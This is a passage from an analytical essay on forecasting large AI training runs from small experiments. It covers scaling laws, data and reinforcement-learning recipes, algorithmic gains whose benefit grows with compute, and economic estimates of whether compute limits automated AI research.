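and a share of 80% gives r = 0.81. In the selection model from drug research, that is an excellent test. Picking the best of 25 candidates with it gives an expected quality of 1.6 standard deviations above average, against 2.0 for a perfect test. Many of the wrong choices probably involved recipes of similar quality, where a mistake costs little.

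But the 150-million-parameter models used about 2% of the compute of the final, billion-parameter models, because the number of tokens grew with the number of parameters. Relative to the final models, that puts them in the range of near-frontier experiments rather than small ones. The final models were small, at about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest Olmo 3 model. Repeating the study at the frontier would take 25 frontier runs.

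Magnusson and colleagues also tried to predict the winners by fitting a scaling law to each recipe, but none of the eight methods they tried made better choices than ranking the recipes at one size with the same compute. Scaling laws should in principle work better, because they can show that a recipe which is behind at small sizes will later overtake another. The curves often crossed, but real crossings were hard to tell from chance. For some recipes, the accuracy of identical billion-parameter runs varied with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points.

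The results depended heavily on how the small models were scored. On the programming problems in HumanEval, the small models' accuracy did not help in choosing data, but the Olmo team's proxy, the probability a model gave to the correct answer, predicted about 80% of the choices correctly. On five benchmarks, including HumanEval, this proxy predicted more than 80% of the choices correctly with only 0.01% of the final compute. On two mathematics benchmarks, its predictions were still little better than guesses.

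Loss is a less reliable guide for choosing data than for choosing a network design, because which data looks better depends on the text researchers use to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On a question-answering benchmark, RedPajama seemed to give better performance at a given loss when they measured loss on web pages, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on programming code.

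### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Until recently, there was no established way to forecast the results of reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours looking for one. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted the curve

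R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60% and B = 2, its pass rate is 45% at C_mid, 54% at twice that compute and 58% at four times.

The researchers first compared individual design choices on a model with 8 billion parameters, in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Then they reverted one choice at a time to its original version and trained each variant for 16,000 chip-hours. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 chip-hours closely predicted the rest. In their largest run, they predicted the result at 100,000 chip-hours from the first 50,000. They also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of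 its network for each token, and predicted its result at 45,000 chip-hours from the first 16,000. Both forecasts were close. From three repeated runs, they estimated a margin of error of two percentage points for the fitted curve's ceiling.

Comparing early scores would have been misleading in several cases. Small batches looked better at first but reached a lower ceiling. Allowing the model to write longer answers slowed its early progress but improved the final result. The fitted curves could distinguish a fast start from a high ceiling if the runs were long enough.

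These forecasts used the first part of a run to predict the rest of the same run, over a factor of two or three in compute. They are therefore more like interim results from a clinical trial than an animal test, since the developer has to pay for a large part of the run before making the forecast. Khatri and colleagues leave laws that relate different model sizes to future work. Their method still saves money, because a 16,000-hour run costs about a sixth as much as a 100,000-hour one and can rule out recipes with a low ceiling.

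*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests these forecasts again. The ceiling typically shows only late in training, after more compute than most researchers have, so some use a simpler law in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Both laws fitted the data very well. Up to twice the compute, they gave reliable forecasts for mathematics and for average scores, but the results for programming and planning varied more. The simpler law must eventually fail, because it lets the pass rate rise past 100%. It also gives no estimate of the ceiling, which a developer needs when choosing a method for a long run.

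### Faults that appear only in larger runs

Researchers who use small runs to forecast a large one assume that it will behave the same way, but some methods fail only beyond a certain amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues limited their first comparisons to about 4,000 chip-hours because some design choices made training unstable beyond that. Runs stopped at 2,000 chip-hours would not have revealed this instability.

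The effect of a fault can also depend on the size of the model. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts and the chips that train the model on them use different software and calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. These mismatches can disturb training. Khatri and colleagues reduced them by calculating the last layer more precisely, which raised the performance ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early test. In the finished recipe, this fix made hardly any difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but clearly helped the larger mixture-of-experts model. A team that tested only the smaller model might have removed it.

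Small runs can sometimes show that a method will be difficult to scale. An example is the position of normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network within a manageable range. The original design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, put them after each main step of calculation, which made training delicate. Putting them before each step helps most in deep networks, which are expensive to test, and researchers took almost three years to settle which position was better.

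Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They trained more than 1,500 models, which together used about as much compute as training five models with a billion parameters each. The older design was harder to tune at every size, and tuning became only slightly easier as the models grew. The newer design also had a lower loss over the range they tested.

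Extrapolation alone could have given the wrong answer. When the researchers estimated E separately for each design, the older one appeared to perform better at very large sizes. When they assumed the same E for both, the newer one stayed ahead. They gave more weight to the results near the data and the signs of difficult tuning than to the distant forecast. But they already knew which design the field had chosen, so their conclusion is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about an open question would be.

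### Predicting what a model will be able to do

Loss is easier to measure than the outcome of a typical clinical trial. A trial that runs until 300 strokes have occurred provides 300 events to analyze, while a developer can measure loss on ten million tokens. If the standard deviation of loss across tokens is 3 and we treat the tokens as independent, the average has a sampling error of about 0.001. Loss also changes gradually, so developers can detect small improvements, whereas a drug that narrowly misses its trial's endpoint has failed.

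But users want a model that can do their work, and loss is only a surrogate for that, as bone density is for fractures. Lourie and colleagues reexamined the 46 tasks in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* to see how well loss predicts performance. As loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend.

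The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one set of models but improved smoothly in another. Some trends were missing because of the experiment rather than the task. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend across models with a narrow range of losses, but it did across a wider range.

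Researchers at Apple disagree that such forecasts are unreliable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss and predicted accuracy Q directly from compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α.

For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first corrected the accuracy for guessing. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, ten times as much compute should raise the score to 65%. They trained 130 models, with up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted the formula to the runs below 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. On 12 benchmarks, their forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute were wrong by an average of two percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

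Other methods may reduce the error further. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks, trained all the models consistently, and fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. Their results show that developers can forecast performance over a moderate distance once models have begun to succeed at a task, but not that developers could have predicted when the first success would come. They also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, while a factor of about 1,800 separated the Olmo team's data experiments from its final run.

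Researchers may need to know only that a change is an improvement, not what the improved model will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities if they have the same loss, even when their designs differ. A developer could then choose between designs by loss alone. This does not work for changes to the data, and it doesn't cover post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can greatly change performance on a task without any change in pre-training compute.

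Long tasks are probably the hardest to forecast, because small errors in the predicted success rate per step compound. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 50 steps and fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it finishes 8% of its attempts (0.95⁵⁰). At 99%, it finishes 61%. A developer who predicted 98% per step when the true figure was 99% would expect it to finish only 36% of its attempts. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so performance may change less abruptly, but the developer would then also have to predict how well they correct them.

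Small models give little help here because they hardly ever finish such tasks. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 1,000 attempts on average to see one success, and each may take hours. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with short programming problems and left out those that its smaller models could not solve even with many attempts. Khatri and colleagues name agent tasks as a subject for future research. Developers can measure progress on the separate steps, much as drug researchers measure a compound's effects on cells, but they may have to train the large model to learn whether it can complete the whole task.

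## Experiments on improvements whose benefit depends on scale

Researchers who test ideas in small runs usually keep the ones that help and drop the rest. This works well if a change gives about the same benefit at every size, but it would discard the most valuable changes if those do nothing for small models or make them worse. Drug researchers make the same mistake when they reject a compound that fails in mice but would have worked in people. If major AI improvements often help only large models, automating small experiments would speed up the search for minor improvements, but only those who can afford large runs would find the major ones.

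The compute-equivalent gain of such an improvement varies with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) compute to match what the old one achieves with C. One small test is enough to measure f if it is 2 at every scale, but if it is 2 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 200 at 10²² FLOP, a test at the smaller scale underestimates the gain at the larger one a hundredfold.

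### Looking for the source of a 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to work out which methods were responsible. They published their results in November 2025 and have since revised them.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time. The researchers started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older components, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Normalising before each step of calculation instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, the usual modern rule for adjusting the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with a simpler rule, and a newer way of encoding the position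 of each word reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

When the researchers reverted four components together, the fitted curves showed a 1.33-fold loss of efficiency, compared with the 3.55-fold loss implied by multiplying the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original because nothing around it fits. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, since individual training curves gave 2.7 instead of 1.33. A shortfall in this range would reduce how much one frontier run could gain from combining many improvements. Ten gains of 1.1 times each would combine to between 1.2 and 2.1 times instead of 2.6.

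All the tested changes together, including the move from the older type of network to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

The older network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. A transformer can look back at every earlier token directly, and can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the removable part of the loss for each:

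transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage depends on the target loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. On these curves, the advantage grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. A transformer with the older components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer, which suggests that most changes since 2017 help about equally at all sizes.

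The second scale-dependent change corrected Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between parameters and text. The researchers used published scaling laws to calculate the gain from this change. They assumed that developers had followed the old advice, though for many models nobody knows whether they did.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023, the extended curves give a gain of 352 for the transformer and 3.7 for the better division of compute. Everything else contributes 2.6. The product is about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms, and on that scale the two changes account for 88% of the total:

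log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88.

### How far to trust the 88%

The largest transformer in these experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. When the researchers changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% up or down, while holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for the larger share of the gain throughout that range, so it is more certain that they contributed the most than exactly what percentage they contributed.

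Uneven tuning could bias the exponents themselves. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for both, but acknowledge that wider searches at every size might narrow the gap. This is a serious possibility, because Kaplan's error came from small models with badly chosen settings.

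If the results are roughly right, progress in methods has been much slower for anyone without a growing supply of chips. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the period might be only about 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year at the frontier. A 20-fold gain is less than the 32-fold gain expected from ten years of Moore's law. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote somewhat higher rates from the same work, 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold a year.

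But a gain that grows with scale can still be visible in small models. The transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the easier of the two targets. Extrapolated to less compute, the fitted curves cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in less than a tenth of a second. A researcher who compared the two designs at any practical size in these experiments would have chosen the transformer.

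### Which inventions count as compute-dependent

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known inventions into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at all scales, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm at small scale but bring large benefits at larger scale. They classed the transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention (in which each token looks back at only some of the earlier ones) and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. From published results, they estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer, and about a 1.7-fold gain each for layer normalisation and rotary position encoding, which they classed as compute-independent.

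They also ran tests of their own. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a post about the first version of the work by one of its authors, describes a model with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together gave it a gain of about 3.5. The revised paper instead lists two models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
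|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two rows fit the theory, since both methods hurt the small model but barely hurt the larger one. The first three rows fit it badly, because the combined gain from supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The training runs lasted only 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge, which may have affected the comparison.

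The results for the larger model also contain a mistake or an unexplained feature. Multi-query and sparse attention both ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), and a method that reaches a lower loss with the same compute should have a gain above 1. The table gives sparse attention a gain of 0.96, but its loss was much lower than the unmodified model's, so its true gain at this size may have been well above that.

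Sanderson and colleagues did not test the two most important inventions in the compute-dependent class, the transformer and mixture-of-experts. They classed both from the literature, without training an LSTM to compare with the transformer or building a mixture-of-experts model.

Multi-query attention is unusual in this class because its main purpose is to make finished models faster. A transformer has many attention heads, which process earlier tokens in parallel. As it generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every head and every earlier token. With multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values, so a model with 32 heads stores 1/32 as many. This saving becomes more valuable as models get larger and texts get longer, but researchers can calculate it in advance. They need experiments only to check that quality does not suffer, and a test of training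 loss, like the one in the table, cannot measure the gain in speed.

### What the first small runs showed

The early history of the largest advances is hard to reconcile with Josephson's conclusion that they "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". According to Sanderson and colleagues, the smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train in 2017, and the best rival for translating English into French had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹. An H100 at 25% utilisation could repeat the transformer's run in about four hours.

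Mixture-of-experts layers were already useful in 2017 in models far smaller than today's. Multi-query attention cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8 in its first tests in 2019, with almost no change in translation quality. Sanderson and colleagues say that researchers may often discover compute-dependent inventions in small experiments, and that their classes describe where the largest benefits appear.

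Small runs were enough to discover these three inventions, but it is still unclear whether they are enough to predict how much an invention will help at full scale. A small gain that will grow with scale is easy to confuse with one that won't. If a laboratory has 50 ideas with a measured gain of 1.2 and room for ten in its next run, it needs to know which ones improve with scale.

The historical record is also a biased sample. We know about the transformer because it succeeded, and it was easy to notice because it succeeded early. An invention that looked bad at every size its inventors could test would probably have gone unpublished, so nobody can count such cases.

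### Two curves that cross

Suppose a new method is worse than the old one in small models and better in large ones. Both have the same irreducible loss. As training compute C grows, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.07) with the old method and C^(−0.09) with the new one. The curves cross at 10²⁰ FLOP, where both reducible losses are 1.

| Compute (FLOP) | Removable loss, old method | Removable loss, new method | Compute-equivalent gain of the new method |
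|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.62 | 1.86 | 0.14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.38 | 1.51 | 0.27 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.52 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 0.72 | 0.66 | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.52 | 0.44 | 14 |

A researcher who tested the new method only at 10¹⁷ FLOP would find that it does as well as the old method with one seventh of the compute, and would drop it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have done as well as the old method with 14 times the compute.

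Three tests at different scales show the new method's disadvantage shrinking as compute grows. Its removable loss is 15% higher than the other method's at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 10% higher at 10¹⁸ and 5% higher at 10¹⁹. By simple extrapolation, the methods should perform equally at about 10²⁰. The six runs, two per test, would together use about 1/45,000 of the compute of one run at 10²⁴.

Whether this works depends on how precise the tests are. Suppose chance moves the loss of each run by about 0.01. The base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two losses falls by 0.020 for each tenfold increase in compute, and the slope estimated from the three tests has a standard error of about 0.003. The crossing would then very probably lie between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, and running a larger test would be an easy decision.

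If chance moves each loss by 0.05, the standard error rises to about 0.016, nearly as large as the slope, and about one time in ten the new method would seem to be falling further behind. Spacing the runs closely also makes the crossing harder to locate. With noise of only 0.01 but tests at 1, 2 and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the crossing could lie anywhere from 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to far beyond any affordable run.

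Running every test 25 times would reduce random noise from 0.05 to 0.01, and the whole set would still use only about 1/1,800 of the final run's compute. But repetition does not correct a bad learning rate. If the settings suit the old method better, and more so at some sizes than at others, all 25 repeats will have the same bias.

The calculation also depends on the curves keeping their shape. Lourie and colleagues' comparison of normalisation layers showed how a different estimate of the irreducible loss can reverse the predicted winner at large sizes. Some methods may also have no effect below a certain size. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from Forethought, says reinforcement learning might be one, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. If three small models never succeed, their results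 can't be used to estimate the size at which success begins.

Curves can cross in the other direction too. According to a paper the essay cites, filtering training data helps at small compute but does harm when compute is large enough. If so, a researcher who ran only small tests would adopt a method that makes the final model worse.

How much this slows research depends on how laboratories choose ideas. In a February 2025 interview quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described researchers picking the ideas that work at small scale, checking them at medium scale, and trying the successful ones in larger experiments. He hoped that automation could make this process 100 times faster. If ideas pass the first stage only when they already help, a faster process will discard methods like the one in the table sooner. Testing each idea at three sizes and keeping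 those that are catching up as size increases would take more compute per idea, but it would save some of these methods.

### A prediction about mixture-of-experts

Researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group have shown that small runs can predict a gain that grows with scale. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which contain small networks, called experts, that are each used for only some tokens. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute an ordinary model needed to match the loss of a mixture-of-experts model. They first found good settings for each type of model at each compute budget, which removes much of the tuning problem. They trained more than 300 models.

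The experiments compared designs at compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew as compute increased and as each token used a smaller share of the experts. A formula fitted to these runs predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts per token.

To test it, the team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which each token used 0.85 billion, and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion. Both processed the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model finished with a lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores, using about a seventh of the computation.

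This is good evidence that an improvement's benefit can depend on scale and still be predictable. But it comes from only one pair of models, at a compute budget about 30 times that of the largest runs used to fit the formula, whereas Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves by a factor of 65,000. Mixture-of-experts was also ahead at every budget that Tian and colleagues tried, so they predicted how a lead would grow, which is easier than predicting that a method in last place will eventually win.

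The result also means the 88% may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a constant gain of 2. If its gain grows with compute, as Forethought points out, an even larger share of past progress depended on scale.

### Did scaling up decide which methods developers found?

Compute budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. Developers who expect to train much larger models soon have a strong reason to look for methods whose benefit grows with model size. The record of improvements would then consist mostly of scale-dependent ones, even if many others had been available.

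For example, suppose one method triples efficiency at every size, and another does nothing at 10¹⁸ FLOP but improves efficiency 30-fold at 10²⁴. If a model can use only one, a developer planning a run at 10²⁴ would choose the second, and historians would later credit nearly all the progress to scale. But a developer limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP would have used the first. The 20-fold gain at small scale may therefore understate what researchers could achieve if they put all their effort into getting more from a fixed supply of chips.

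Some evidence counts against this reply. Researchers proposed many variants of the LSTM when all language models were small, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most of the variants brought little benefit. But these were variations on one design, so they don't show what a wider search would have found.

Forethought describes how growth in compute could also make discoveries easier. As compute budgets rise, new methods become worthwhile, and those that improve with scale become easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer until now, even a careless version would beat an LSTM by a huge margin at the model sizes developers use today. A researcher might find the same invention in a small experiment, but only by tuning it well and recognising that a modest advantage was important. On this account, more compute partly replaces good judgement, and a laboratory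 without the extra compute would need better judgement or many more attempts.

Tom Davidson, who wrote a paper with Eth on whether AI research could accelerate without new hardware, made two objections that Josephson discusses: researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and progress in methods has not slowed even though few laboratories can do frontier runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects without a frontier run. The answer is reasonable, but in giving it Josephson concedes much of Davidson's point. If runs of that size are enough, research is limited by the supply of mid-sized experiments, and a laboratory can do many of these at once.

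*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute developers used to create 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half could have been developed with eight or fewer H100s. Eight H100s running for a month at 25% utilisation provide about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/200 of the compute used in the largest Olmo 3 pre-training run. The count gives minor adjustments and major inventions equal weight, so it doesn't show that half the progress took so little compute.

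The compute required for innovations that used significant resources doubled each year. OpenAI's total computing capacity nearly quadrupled in 2024. At those rates, a leading developer could run almost twice as many of these projects each year as the year before, while a university with a fixed cluster could run half as many.

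## Economic models of research that needs large experiments

Automated researchers can speed up AI research only to the extent that extra labour can replace experiments. In drug development it can replace few of them, because a company short of trial patients gains little by hiring more chemists. Economists have tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experiments in AI research, and their answers range from very easily to not at all, mostly because they disagree about what counts as an experiment.

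### How fast research can go on a fixed supply of chips

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where Y is the pace of progress, K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or automated) and α is the weight of compute. Y, K and L all equal 1 today. The parameter ρ is another way of expressing the elasticity of substitution, since σ = 1/(1−ρ). A negative ρ therefore means that σ is below 1 and the scarcer input limits output.

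Suppose a developer keeps its compute at K = 1 and adds researchers without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the pace of progress approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, the ceiling is about 6 times today's pace (2^2.5) at ρ = −0.4 and 32 times (2^5) at ρ = −0.2.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
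| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | None |

At ρ = −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a process that spends half its time on the part that gets faster. Higher values of ρ allow for researchers changing how they work when labour is plentiful, for example by planning each experiment more carefully.

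Tom Davidson presents this calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to dispute it. The ρ of −0.4 comes from a 2014 study of American factories by Oberfield and Raval, who estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited that study to argue that compute would stop a self-reinforcing acceleration before software became ten times as efficient. As Davidson understands it, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

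The equal weights are an assumption, and the ceiling depends heavily on them. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its spending so that an extra dollar buys the same progress from either input, each input's weight equals its share of spending. At MiniMax and Z.ai, research compute is roughly 70% of spending on research compute and staff, even without the final training runs. Giving compute a weight of 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.4 at ρ = −0.4 and from 32 to 6 at ρ = −0.2.

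### Estimating σ from what AI companies buy

Factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ from AI companies themselves. Their model of how algorithms improve is

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ,

where A is the quality of algorithms, θ is a constant and F is the production function for research effort. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

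Once AI systems can replace human researchers, better algorithms let a company run more of them on the same chips, so L grows with A. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit as long as φ + λ is above 1, which earlier studies suggest is possible. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits F, and progress can accelerate only if φ alone is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced the same acceleration.

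To estimate σ, they looked at how companies responded to prices. A company that minimises its costs will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper, and σ measures how much more:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r),

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. At σ = 2.58 a company would use about 380 times as much compute per employee. At σ = 0.5 it would use only about three times as much, and compute's share of its spending would fall.

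But a fixed amount of compute pays for fewer useful tests as frontier models grow, if researchers trust only tests of a certain relative size. In a second version of the model, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

E = x × K_res / K_tra.

K_res is compute for research, K_tra is compute for training released models, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can trust a test that uses a thousandth of a full run's compute, x is 1,000. For OpenAI in 2024, E would be roughly 940 if x were 100.

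The scaling experiments suggest that x varies with the research question. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models with at most 1/10,000 of its compute, so x was at least 10,000 for that purpose. For a skill that appears only in the largest models, x is close to 1. Whitfill and Wu treat x as a constant, so its value does not affect their estimate of σ. If automated researchers became better at extrapolating from small experiments, x would rise, and the same chips could run more experiments.

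One frontier experiment costs r × K_tra / x, so the equation for this version has an additional term:

ln(K_res/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1−σ) × ln K_tra.

Whitfill and Wu fitted both equations to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list add up to only 25. The headcounts include product and operations staff. Some wages come from financial statements, and the rest from sources such as job advertisements. They priced compute at the rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

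| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Labour and compute seem to replace each other easily when the estimate uses raw compute, but not at all when it uses frontier experiments. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but zero is well within the margin of error of the −0.10 estimate. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

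The two versions disagree because the prices they use moved in opposite directions. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if compute could replace labour. But training runs grew so fast that a frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. On that measure, companies kept paying for something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

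Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute version is a slight exception to their statement that results were qualitatively similar in every check. With different compute prices, its σ falls to 0.89, just below 1, which implies a ceiling. At equal weights, that ceiling is more than 300 times today's pace, so it would hardly matter in practice.

### Training compute on both sides of the equation

The estimate for frontier experiments has a more serious problem. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of experiments, K_res / K_tra, is then 1/3 for every company in every year, so the regression has no variation in experiments from which to estimate how companies trade them against labour.

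Training compute also appears on both sides. With K_res = K_tra/3, the equation that Whitfill and Wu fitted is

ln(K_tra / 3H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + b × ln K_tra.

Subtracting ln K_tra from both sides and reversing the signs gives

ln H = constant − σ × ln(w/r) + (1−b) × ln K_tra.

Ordinary regression gives exactly the same σ from either equation, so the −0.10 describes only headcount. For a given amount of training compute, and after allowing for permanent differences between companies, a 10% rise in wages relative to compute prices went with about 1% more employees. A company that was hiring as fast as it could find good people might show the same pattern whatever its σ. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but much of this is because training compute helps to predict itself.

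The repetition also weakens an argument against the raw-compute version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if that version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed a great deal. However, any unexplained jump in a company's training compute now appears on both sides of the equation, so the estimate could change even if the raw-compute version were correct.

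Suppose that, for a given amount of training compute, the true ratio of research to training compute rises by δ per cent when wages rise by 1% relative to compute prices. The correct estimate of σ is then −0.10 + δ, which is 0.4 if δ is 0.5 and 0.9 if δ is 1. By fixing the ratio, Whitfill and Wu assumed that δ is zero, which largely determines the answer in advance. They acknowledge in a footnote that this version could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

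If the ratio of research compute to final training compute were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would change only the constant. OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was probably about 9 instead of 1/3, which alone would not affect σ. But the ratio has probably changed over time. In the Olmo project it rose from about 1 to 4.6, although the earlier figure mostly covers pre-training.

The raw-compute version uses the same proxy for research compute, so the 2.58 measures how fast training compute per employee grew as chips became cheaper. Companies scaled up training largely because bigger models worked better and investors were willing to pay for them. Some of that growth would have happened even if chip prices had not fallen, but the regression counts it as substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

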